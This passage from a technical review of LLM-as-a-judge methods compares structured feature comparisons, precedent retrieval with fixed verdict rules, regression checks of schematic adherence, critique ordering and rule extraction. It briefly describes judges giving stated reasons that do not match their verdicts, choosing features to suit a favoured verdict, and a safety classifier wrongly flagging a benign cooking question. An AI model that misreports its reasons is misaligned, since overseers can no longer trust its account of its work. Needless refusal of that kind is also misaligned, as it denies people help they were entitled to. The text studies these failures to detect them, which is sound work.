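GPT-5 built the outline in three stages that resemble a structured comparison. It first listed the questions the case raised. It then attached passages and rulings to each question and flagged any question without evidence. Finally, it marked each element as critical, important or routine. It was instructed not to predict the outcome at any stage. The model under test then read the outline and decided the case.

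The table gives the share of decisions that matched the Court's and a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, both averaged over the seven models.

| Material added | Correct outcome | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.64 |
| Checklist | 74.9% | 0.64 |
| Similar passages | 80.2% | 0.68 |
| Structural retrieval | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| Both, in separate sections | 90.1% | 0.71 |
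| Both, merged into an outline | 95.6% | 0.78 |

The checklist is the nearest equivalent to a fixed feature list, and the only treatment that tests structure without added case law. It made no significant difference to outcomes, while all four retrieval treatments did. Structural retrieval did better than retrieval of similar passages, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because structural retrieval also supplied rulings and examples, and up to 20,000 tokens of material compared with 12,000.

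The pattern also differs between models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o finished training before the Court decided the 13 cases, so they couldn't have memorized the rulings. Both got every case right with similar passages, compared with 87.2% and 92.3% with structural retrieval. For GPT-5 at high effort, similar passages lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 53.9% and the outline raised it to 100%, so retrieved case law can evidently reduce a strong model's accuracy unless it is organized first.

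With 13 cases, though, each case is worth 7.7 points, more than the gap between the last two rows of the table. The Court's guide dates from 2025 and could mention some of the test cases. The training data for GPT-5, which wrote the outline for every model, may also have included some of the rulings. The researchers added the checklist and the outline after registering their plan for the other four treatments.

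The reasoning scores warrant more caution than the outcomes because AI judges supplied 85% of each score and rewarded precise citations, which the outline provided ready-made. The biggest improvements were in the use of precedent and the traceability of sources. Engel and colleagues also report a composite score that includes the quality of retrieval. By their definition, the composite should equal the reasoning score without retrieval, but the published values for the baseline and the checklist are only three-quarters of the reasoning score. This makes the benefit of retrieval look larger, so the table leaves the composite out.

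That composite measure of reasoning quality only weakly predicted whether the outcome was correct. It scored 0.60 at separating right from wrong decisions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Explaining before the verdict

A structured comparison also makes the judge write more before it decides, which could help or hurt regardless of what the list contains. Feng, Wang and colleagues tested this with 13 models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025). One prompt had the judge explain its choice between two answers before giving a verdict, and the other asked only for the verdict. The explanations were free-form, with no required list of features.

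The researchers used 650 questions with six answers each, and each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. They measured how often the two verdicts on a pair did not match, which requires no human labels. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six. The table gives the rate of mismatched verdicts (lower is better) for some of the judges, first with an explanation and then without one.

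| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. The researchers conclude that weaker models need to write explanations, while some of the strongest don't. The evidence is mixed, because GPT-4o mini, a small model, became more consistent on both sets when it stopped explaining. Some of the judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reason internally, so the second prompt removed only their visible explanation.

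Feng, Wang and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. On the hard set, this reduced the rate of mismatched verdicts by 16.1%. A judge using precedents could likewise list the new case's relevant features once and use that list with every precedent, so that it can't emphasize the setting in one precedent and the motive in the next.

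A judge can of course be consistent and wrong, for instance by always going by the hospital setting.

### Missed, invented and convenient features

A judge can fill in every line of a structured comparison and still miss a feature because the fixed list has no place for it or because nothing in the precedents draws attention to it. In the human rights experiment, GPT-5 reduced a related risk by flagging in its outline the questions for which it had found no evidence. A structured comparison prompt can instruct the judge to do the same.

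Invented features are harder to notice in a tidy table because it looks trustworthy. Yan and colleagues had people choose between two texts, then showed them an SC² table and let them revise their choice. Tables chosen by the tournament tended to help people correct wrong choices, while tables made without the consistency check could mislead them. Some people complained about made-up content in the tables, more often when there had been no check. But the check only compares entries for overlap, so a consistent table can still be false.

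Requiring a quotation for each feature, as in the prompt for the job cut, catches features with no basis in the facts, but not bad interpretations of real quotations. Similarly, the 22 permitted elements in structural retrieval stopped the model from making up legal concepts, but it could still choose an element that didn't fit the case.

The third failure is the hardest to detect. A judge that already favours a verdict can pick features to support it. For example, a judge inclined to condemn the hospital staff who hide the farewell party could write that the patient is vulnerable, that the staff owe the patient honesty, and that they acted together to deceive. Each point is true, supported by a quotation, and distinct from the others, but the list omits that the patient would be glad of the surprise and has no decision to make that depends on knowing about the party.

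Feng, Wang and colleagues describe something similar in a debate between copies of one model playing different roles. The first speaker wrongly asserted that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass, and rejected an answer for mentioning them. The second agreed and added that the other answer was easier to understand, and the third praised that answer's structure. Neither the second nor the third speaker checked the claim about tektites, and the panel chose the worse answer. A single judge could make the same mistake if the first feature it lists commits it to a verdict and it then lists other features to support that verdict.

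The order of the output can make this worse. Engel and colleagues asked their models to state the conclusion first and the legal reasoning second. For a model that doesn't reason before it answers, such as GPT-4o, the written reasons came too late to affect the decision. Features listed first can influence the verdict, but they may not, since a model may lean towards a verdict as soon as it has read the facts.

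A developer can make selective listing harder by asking for the strongest features on each side, or by having one model write the list and another decide from it. The second model should see only the list, unlike the preference model in SC², which also had the original texts. The first model can still slant the list, and the second can still weigh it badly. The developer can rule out bad weighing by replacing the second model with a fixed rule that computes the verdict from the sorted features.

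## Deriving the verdict from the comparison

A fixed rule can determine the verdict from the comparison instead of the judge. Alternatively, the judge can decide freely after writing its comparison, or a second model call can decide from the feature table alone. These three methods differ in what can influence the verdict without appearing in the comparison.

### What can still enter unstated

A judge that doesn't have to derive its verdict from its comparison table can also use the facts, the precedents and their recorded verdicts. It may write that the employee's mortgage matters most and still excuse the manager because most of the precedents were judged "acceptable". SC² works this way, since its preference model reads the original texts as well as the comparison.

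*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes two checks for judges that write a critique and then a verdict. In the first, a separate model reads both and decides whether the critique supports the verdict. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong, but a match proves little because the judge may have written the critique to suit a verdict it already favoured. In the second, the judge repeats each verdict under a conservative, a neutral and a permissive decision rule, and the researchers count how often it stays the same. This check exposes how much it takes before the judge calls something wrong. A feature table never shows this, so two judges could agree on every line about the job cut and still differ on it.

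Giving a second call only the table keeps the wording of the facts from influencing the verdict, but the table's wording still can. For example, "the manager conceals the job cut" sounds worse than "the manager doesn't mention the job cut". The entries can also reveal details that the table leaves out, as when "the patient asked" shows that the case takes place in a hospital. The second model also has to weigh the entries, so whether a kind motive excuses the manager depends on that model's moral views.

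A fixed rule for combining scores makes their weights public. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, an AI judge scores each answer on ten dimensions, such as legal grounding, terminology and correctness of the result. The scores add up to a maximum of 100 points, and the total is converted to the German grade scale of 0 to 18. Anyone can recompute the grade from the ten scores, but they can't recompute the scores themselves. If the judge's general impression of an answer raises all ten scores, the grade rises too, and the record looks as if the answer had earned each score separately.

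### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang apply a fixed rule to whole precedents instead of features. For each new case, their method works as follows:

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one.
2. The judge marks each of them as a precedent or as not applying.
3. The program adopts the most common recorded verdict among the marked cases. If there is a tie, the marked case closest to the new one decides between the tied verdicts.

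If the judge marks nothing, the program treats all 15 cases as tied and takes the verdict from the one with the most similar text, even though the judge has rejected every precedent.

The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old. In each call, it received one past case with its recorded verdict and output only "relevant" or "not relevant", never an overall verdict.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the judge decided whether to keep or remove a comment in one of three Reddit forums, and the moderators' actual decisions counted as correct. In the second, it rated a post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the average rating of a particular group of people counted as correct. For comparison, a judge without precedents received the forum's published rules or the criteria from the original toxicity study.

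They also ran the experiment with 95 people. After marking the cases, each person gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the marked precedents. The researchers could therefore score the same session twice, once with the majority of the marked cases as the verdict (binding precedents) and once with the person's own verdict (non-binding). The table shows the gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

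| Group | Language model, binding | People, binding | People, non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had often seen toxic posts | +23.6 | +16.7 | n.s. |
| Toxicity, raters who had also been targets | +20.8 | +19.1 | n.s. |
| Comments in Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 | n.s. |
| Comments in Games | +32.9 | +16.0 | n.s. |
| Comments in AmItheAsshole | +10.6 (n.s.) | +3.3 (n.s.) | +20.0 |

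In the first four groups, people who read 15 past cases and marked the ones that applied did no better than people with guidelines when they chose the verdict themselves. They did better only when the majority of the cases they had marked determined the verdict instead. The evidence for this difference is limited because the researchers compared each version with guidelines but didn't compare the two versions directly. The samples were also small, with only ten comments from Coronavirus and 20 from Games. The researchers didn't test non-binding precedents with the language model because the cases would not all fit in its prompt. The cases would fit in current models' prompts, so that test is now possible.

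In AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, the task was to decide whether a comment should stay up. People did better with precedents than with guidelines when they could decide freely, but not significantly better when the precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang suggest this is because some of the forum's comments are long and detailed, which gives the search more chances to pick up spurious similarities. A relevant precedent may also have the wrong verdict for the new comment because of some other detail, which a person can take into account but the majority rule can't.

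On a larger set of cases, the language model did better with binding precedents than with guidelines in every group. The gain for AmItheAsshole was 13.3 points, which was now significant, but the gain for Coronavirus was only 9.2 points.

An earlier version of the paper tested moral verdicts. The judge had to say whether the person who wrote a post on AmItheAsshole was at fault, and the community's verdict counted as correct. Compared with guidelines, precedents raised accuracy by 9.6 points for crowdworkers and by 25 points for a language model. The model saw all the precedents in one prompt, marked them, counted their verdicts and then wrote the final decision. Because the model made that decision itself, the 25-point gain is not evidence for having a program enforce a rule.

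#### A mark without a reason

To save labour, Chen and Zhang ask only whether a past case is a good precedent, not why. The record of a decision might show that three of the 15 comments apply and that moderators removed all three. A reader can look up those three comments but has to guess what they have in common with the new comment.

The paper defines the mark more strictly than the prompts do. Under the paper's definition, a case doesn't apply if it differs in some critical respect, so that the argument for the past decision would not carry over. In the appendix prompt, a past decision is relevant if "the new comment exhibits some similarities to the past comment". Two cases set in a hospital would pass that test. A model that followed this instruction literally would make spurious analogies, and verdicts under the majority rule would be based on them.

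The model also saw each recorded verdict while it decided whether the case was relevant, so a hidden preference for one verdict could determine which cases it kept. Chen and Zhang calculated how accurate the method would be if the judge always picked the best available precedents. With larger sets of retrieved cases, this upper limit was consistently close to 100%, which means that at least one retrieved case nearly always had the correct verdict. Whenever the set also contains a case with the opposite verdict, the judge can reach either verdict by choosing which precedents to keep.

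To measure what the marking contributes, one can compare the results with a simple majority vote of all 15 retrieved cases. Chen and Zhang plot this vote in their graphs but give no figures or significance test for the difference. Their comparison with guidelines doesn't isolate the effect of marking, because 15 similar comments with the moderators' decisions show how strict a forum is in practice, which its published rules may not. Some of the gain over guidelines would probably remain without the marking.

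### When the majority and the reasons disagree

The majority rule does not use the reasons for the decisions in the marked precedents. Horty's reason-based rule uses only those reasons, and the two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same cases.

Take the manager who hides the coming job cut to spare the employee worry. The employee's decision counts towards "wrong" and the kind motive towards "acceptable". Suppose that the judge marks four of the 15 retrieved cases as precedents:

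| Marked precedent | Recorded verdict | Deciding feature | Present in the job cut? | What it forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues hide a surprise party | acceptable | The person would be glad of the surprise | no | nothing |
| Manager hides an award until the ceremony | acceptable | The person would be glad of the surprise | no | nothing |
| Manager doesn't pass on a client's rude remark | acceptable | The manager wanted to prevent distress | yes | nothing |
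| Doctor withholds a requested diagnosis | wrong | The hidden fact bears on the patient's decision | yes | wrong |

Three of the four verdicts are "acceptable", so the majority rule excuses the manager. The reason-based rule condemns the manager, because the diagnosis is the only precedent that forces a verdict.

The rude remark is the hardest of the three to set aside because it shares a real feature with the job cut. But no decision depended on the remark, so that precedent shows only that a kind motive is enough when nothing important weighs against it. In the diagnosis case, the patient's decision outweighed the kind motive.

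If the store contained ten more surprise parties and the judge marked them all, the majority would grow to 13 to 1, but the reason-based verdict would stay the same. A majority therefore depends partly on which situations are common in the store.

The majority rule does tolerate errors better. One bad record rarely changes a majority, but a single wrongly annotated precedent can force a verdict under the reason-based rule. The majority rule also always returns an answer, while the reason-based rule can leave a case undecided. If the annotator had recorded that the diagnosis case also depended on the patient's request, no precedent would force a verdict on the job cut, and the developer would need a fallback, such as asking a person.

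A judge that followed the paper's strict definition would mark only the diagnosis, and both rules would then produce a verdict against the manager. But the judge would have compared the reasons while marking, and the record would not include that comparison.

### One question per criterion

A developer can also split a judgment by criterion and combine the answers with a formula. One reason to do this is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the ratings of separate qualities. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models judge one criterion at a time in the main experiments.

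*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested whether this makes judges harder to mislead, using eight typed decision models. Such models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. The models in the study chose the better of two responses without seeing precedents, so the results apply to combining criteria and only indirectly to analogies.

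In the standard format, the model answered one overall question. In the decomposed format, it answered six, on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the researchers averaged the six probabilities. One item asked an AI assistant how far it is from Paris. Response A explains that an AI has no location, and response B says it isn't sure. The researchers added a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer B. A model called Jev gave these probabilities for A:

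> (0.87 + 0.87 + 0.92 + 0.88 + 0.78 + 0.88) ÷ 6 = 0.87

With the single overall question, it gave 0.93.

Cues that should not matter, including claimed majorities, invented citations and an emotional tone, reversed 11.3% of verdicts in the decomposed format and 10.9% in the standard one. For verdicts given with equal confidence, the decomposed format lowered the odds of a reversal by 21%. But it also lowered the models' average confidence from 0.87 to 0.84. This produced more close calls, which are easier to reverse, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The decomposed format also cost two to six times as much.

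The averages hide differences between models. Over twelve tests, Clef's rate of wrong reactions beyond those expected by chance fell from 11.8 per 100 prompts in the standard format to 7.7 in the decomposed one, while Tev1's rose from 11.7 to 15.1. The decomposed format also puts each response in a separate field. This layout change alone moved Clef to 10.2 and Tev1 to 13.5, and splitting the question accounts for the rest of each change.

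The answers to the six questions show why the split helped so little. The table gives the average percentage-point change in a response's probability when a cue concerns that response.

| Cue | Helpfulness | Relevance | Accuracy | Depth | Creativity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | −25.9 | −25.9 | −24.6 | −22.9 | −14.4 | −21.9 |
| Claimed majority | +10.4 | +9.8 | +9.0 | +8.9 | +9.8 | +8.9 |
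| Padding | −1.3 | −2.2 | −1.6 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +3.3 |

An emotional tone lowered a response's standing on accuracy almost as much as on helpfulness, although the rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may also have made the texts less clear. The six changes average −22.6 points, and averaging does little to cancel the errors because nearly all of them are in the same direction. Only padding affected the criteria differently, which makes sense because it adds detail but not relevance.

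The researchers sent all six questions in one request, so the results don't show whether a separate call for each would have reduced the halo effect. Even in separate calls, each question would have come with both full responses, including the cue. Similarly, a judge of the job cut that has formed a low opinion of the manager may answer "yes" both when asked whether the secret bears on the employee's decision and when asked whether the motive was selfish.

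When developers use a judge's output as a reward, it also matters whether that output is a verdict or a probability. With four of the cues, including the emotional tone and the claimed majority, the typical model's probability moved by more than ten points on 19–24% of the prompts without changing its verdict. These shifts affect what the trained model learns only if the reward is the probability.

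### What a fixed rule gains and loses

When a program computes the verdict from a list of features, we can be certain that the list determined the verdict. The other two arrangements don't provide this certainty. This is a form of faithfulness, but it covers only the step from the list to the verdict.

The judge's errors and preferences then affect the verdict through how it fills in the table. A judge inclined to excuse the manager can't override the rule, but it can record that the news "may affect the employee's plans" and not count this as a decision. A judge that decides freely may notice a mistake in its table and correct for it, whereas a program applies the rule to whatever the table contains.

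The rule also can't account for a consideration that nobody listed. Suppose the company's shares trade publicly, and the law forbids the manager to tell anyone about the job cut before the official announcement. If the feature list has no entry for legal duties, the program gets the same two features as before and returns "wrong" with the same certainty. The moderation results for AmItheAsshole may reflect this weakness, since people there did better with precedents than with guidelines only when they could depart from the marked precedents. That freedom brought no such gain in the other four groups. A fixed rule is therefore probably a better choice for short, repetitive cases than for moral disputes, which tend to depend on unusual details.

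A developer can also use the rule to set a default that the judge may depart from only by naming a further feature and the side it favours. For the job cut, it would have to write "the law forbids disclosure, which favours 'acceptable'", and a reviewer could check whether the facts include such a law. This gives the judge back some discretion, but every departure is recorded, so people can count and read them. If the departures cite something different each time and nearly always excuse the person in charge, the judge probably has a preference that the list was meant to exclude.

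## Comparing stated features with verdicts across many cases

When a judge lists features and then decides freely, its verdicts may not follow from the list. A developer who has kept the judge's scores and verdicts on a few hundred cases can check how closely the two are related without running the judge again. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this called schematic adherence, the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its scores on the stated criteria can explain.

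### Schematic adherence

For case i, let f<sub>i1</sub>, …, f<sub>ik</sub> be the judge's scores on k criteria and o<sub>i</sub> its overall verdict, expressed as a number. A linear regression finds the weights β that best predict the verdicts from the scores:

> o<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>f<sub>i1</sub> + … + β<sub>k</sub>f<sub>ik</sub> + error

A polynomial model adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, so a criterion can count for more when another score is also high. The fit of either model is

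> R² = 1 − Σ(o<sub>i</sub> − ô<sub>i</sub>)² ÷ Σ(o<sub>i</sub> − ō)²

where ô<sub>i</sub> is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values. On the same data this will be the polynomial one, because that model includes the linear model as a special case.

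Suppose a judge rates how wrong 100 concealments are, from 1 to 5. It also marks whether the hidden fact bears on a decision that the person it was hidden from is entitled to make, and whether that person finds out too late to act on it. The judge gives a 5 when both are true and a 1 otherwise, and each of the four combinations of these two features occurs in 25 cases.

| Bears on a decision (f<sub>1</sub>) | Finds out too late (f<sub>2</sub>) | Verdict | Linear prediction |
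|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Every linear prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 100. The average verdict is 2, and the squared distances from it add up to 25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 300. The linear R² is therefore 1 − 100/300 = 0.67. The polynomial model can use the product of the two marks, so o = 1 + 4f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub> predicts every verdict and schematic adherence is 1.

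Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries, which includes no precedents. Four judges compared responses with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale in the same output.

| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.703 | 0.738 |
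| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

Schematic adherence ranged from about 0.10 to 0.74. Converting the judgments into a ranking of the models raised R² to 0.998. A judge's ranking of models can fit its criteria almost perfectly even when many of its individual verdicts don't. A developer who uses the verdicts as reward depends on the individual ones.

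### Why a high or low value can mislead

A judge could condemn every concealment in a hospital and excuse all others. If it then marked both criteria as present in the hospital cases and absent elsewhere, its schematic adherence would be 1, although neither criterion had affected any verdict. Asking for the criterion scores first, as Feuer and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because the judge may already favour a verdict.

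The halo effect can also raise the value, by pulling all the scores in the same direction. In the Arena-Hard Auto data, the rank correlations between criteria were often above 0.93. When scores are that similar, it is hard to tell from a regression which criterion mattered. High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, since a good response may really be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real quality in essay scoring by measuring the correlation that remained after a statistical model accounted for essay quality. Across 12 judges, this residual halo averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. One group of trained human raters had almost none, and another had about as much as the average judge.

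A low value is just as ambiguous. Some of DeepSeek's low values may come from lost data. When a program couldn't find a score in a judge's output, Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference". Without reasoning, this affected 13–21% of DeepSeek's criterion scores, depending on the setting, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's. If the program found the overall verdict but not the criterion scores, recording "no preference" for those scores would weaken their relationship with the verdict.

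The judge's instructions were to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task, which may also have lowered the values. A judge that followed them might weigh correctness heavily for a medical question and style heavily for a poem, but the regression uses one set of weights for all queries.

Even a fixed rule can be too complex for the regression. Suppose a judge calls a case wrong exactly when all five features are present, and each of the 32 possible combinations is equally common. The features then determine every verdict, but the polynomial model reaches an R² of only 15/31, or about 0.48, because it has no products of three or more features. Horty's reason-based rule can have this form, since a precedent may require several features together and the absence of others.

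Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure a judge's bias as √(1 − R²) from a regression. The value is 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and about 0.95 for DeepSeek without reasoning. Their method compresses the judge's scores and adds random noise to limit the influence of the bias. But the unexplained variation could also come from a sensible rule that the regression can't express, in which case the method would distort good judgments.

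### Separate attribute scores from newer judges

That follow-up used the same four judges, and there seem to be no published schematic adherence values for models released in 2026. The closest results are in *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 21 judges about 50,000 pairs of chatbot responses and similar texts. The judges included recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each judge chose the better response overall and, in separate calls, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or factual accuracy. The separate calls prevented a judge from adjusting its attribute decisions to fit a verdict it had just written.

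A regression on a judge's own attribute scores predicted about 82% of its overall choices. Guessing between two responses already gets about half of the choices right, so this figure isn't comparable with an R² of 0.82. Replacing each judge's own scores with one set shared by all the judges barely changed the accuracy, which was 82.0% instead of 82.2%. The prediction therefore depended mostly on qualities of the responses that many judges recognise, and hardly at all on the individual judge's scores, so a judge could do equally well on this test even if its verdicts had nothing to do with its own scores.

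The weights are more informative about individual judges. They were similar when the researchers fitted them to different halves of a judge's data, but they differed between judges. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. If either judge's output stated that it put correctness first, the weights would be a reason to doubt that statement. Cao and colleagues caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation.

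Differences in weighting could also explain why judges disagree after filling in the same table. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

Telling a judge which criteria to use did not bring its verdicts closer to its attribute scores. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric with the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. Agreement with those labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points, but the attribute scores became 2.6 to 3.5 points worse at predicting the judges' choices. The judges had given those scores without the rubric, which may have changed how they understood the attributes. A program that combined the same six scores using learned weights did better than the rubric for three of the judges and about as well for the fourth.

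### Critiques before and after the verdict

Regressions require scores, but many judges explain their verdicts in prose. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) used an auditor model to check whether these critiques support the verdicts. It compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion on a list. The weighted share of criteria met became the reward for training a small model. The auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, read the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. It accepted a verdict of "met" only if the critique supported every part of the criterion, and accepted "not met" if the critique identified at least one missing or inadequate part.

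In seven of eight combinations of judge, trained model and subject, the auditor found that critiques supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. Judges that gave the verdict first were also the most accurate in five of the eight combinations, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Their verdicts changed least between strict and lenient instructions in seven of the eight. Judges that wrote no critique were the most consistent when asked the same question repeatedly.

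Giving the verdict first also produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons. These are the scores for one of the trained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on four tests:

| Judge | Test | Critique first | No critique | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HealthBench | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Medicine | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ResearchQA | 0.371 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
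| Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.302 | 0.340 | 0.346 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | RaR-Medicine | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.282 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ResearchQA | 0.383 | 0.367 | 0.366 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | RaR-Science | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.334 |

The advantage is clear only with the smaller judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. In a further experiment with a larger trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, giving the verdict before the critique was better on three of the four tests but worse on RaR-Medicine (0.498 versus 0.533).

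Leaving out the critique also led to more identical rewards in one setting. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers from Qwen3-1.7B without a critique, it gave identical rewards to 69.4% of pairs of answers to the same question, about twice as many as with either kind of critique. The trained model can't learn from identical rewards which answer is better, but its final scores were almost the same as with critiques.

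#### What a supporting critique can establish

A critique written after a verdict cannot have caused it, yet these critiques passed the audit more often. Passing the audit therefore shows only that a critique is consistent with the verdict.

A critique written before the verdict could have influenced it, but the audit doesn't show that it did. Evidence of influence requires an intervention, such as changing a feature the critique cites and seeing whether the verdict changes.

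The auditor can also be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that language model outputs often look coherent and plausible even when mistaken. In the protocol study, GPT-OSS-120B also helped set the reference verdicts and graded the trained models, so its errors could have affected all three measures.

### Extracting rules from a judge's verdicts

Another approach is to work out a judge's policy from its verdicts without relying on its own explanations. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, developed two methods for this. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE merges the explanations into rules. In one of their examples, a judge wrongly classifies a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE explains the verdict in four steps:

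1. A separate language model suggests concepts that support each possible verdict, such as "cutting off heads" for "harmful" and "culinary context" for "harmless".
2. A program called LIME removes words from the question and observes how the judge's output changes. It identifies "cut off" as favouring "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" as favouring "harmless".
3. A language model discards any concept that these words don't support.
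4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

The DESPITE part resembles the outweighed features in an annotated precedent. GloVE keeps the links between the two parts when grouping similar concepts from many explanations. A language model proposes labels for each group, and a program called FactReasoner selects the label that follows from the most concepts in that group. After several rounds, this produces a set of rules of the form "harmful IF one concept is present DESPITE certain others".

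Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on two models built to detect harmful content, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The table shows how often the rules matched the judge's verdict. GELPE is an earlier method that builds a decision tree from important words.

| Dataset | Granite: GloVE | Granite: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
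| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE matched Granite Guardian better than GELPE did on six of the seven datasets, but it had no general advantage for LlamaGuard. Some of the high match rates are easy to achieve. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so if the judge flags nearly all of them, a rule that calls everything harmful will match it. XSTest is harder because it mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound alarming. On that dataset, the rules matched the judges 74% and 60% of the time.

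The researchers count the rules' robustness to paraphrasing as a strength, but it can be a weakness when the rules are used to explain a judge. When they added unrelated text around the OpenAIMod items, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points and the rules' accuracy rose by 4. The two had started out about equally accurate, so they must then have disagreed on at least roughly a third of the items, and the rules did not reflect the judge's sensitivity to irrelevant text.

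CLoVE also tests the effect of words rather than concepts. If removing "patient" changes a verdict about concealment, the word could support either "medical setting" or "the patient's right to decide". If the generator suggests only the patient's right to decide, a judge that relies on the medical setting would look principled.

Readers found the rules hard to use. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw GloVE's rules correctly predicted 60% of the judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's.

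### Testing stated reasons against extracted rules

A developer can still use such rules to check the reasons a judge gives. Suppose a judge decides 100 concealment cases and nearly always justifies "wrong" by saying that the hidden fact bears on the person's decision. GloVE, however, produces the rule "wrong IF medical setting DESPITE good intentions". The developer has people mark both features in every case and counts the verdicts:

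| Hospital? | Bears on a decision? | Cases | Judged "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 38 |
| yes | no | 10 | 8 |
| no | yes | 10 | 3 |
| no | no | 40 | 2 |

The stated reason predicts 38 + 2 + 3 + 38 = 81 of the verdicts, and "hospital" predicts 38 + 8 + 7 + 38 = 91. Both figures are high because the features usually occur together. In the 20 cases where the two predictions differ, the stated reason predicts only five verdicts and "hospital" predicts 15. An overall match rate should therefore always come with a separate figure for such cases.

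Having people mark the features matters because the judge could have marked them to fit its verdicts. It could have claimed that a decision was at stake in the eight harmless hospital secrets it condemned, and that none was at stake in the seven serious secrets it excused. The stated reason would then have appeared to predict 96 of the 100 verdicts.

Even with independent marks, "hospital" may only be a proxy for something common in hospitals, such as a professional duty to be honest with the person. A judge could reasonably give that duty weight, and counting more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't show whether the duty or the hospital setting influenced them.

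## Changing the case to see which features move the verdict

To find out whether a judge responds to the hospital setting or to a duty that usually comes with it, a developer can write a case that has one without the other.
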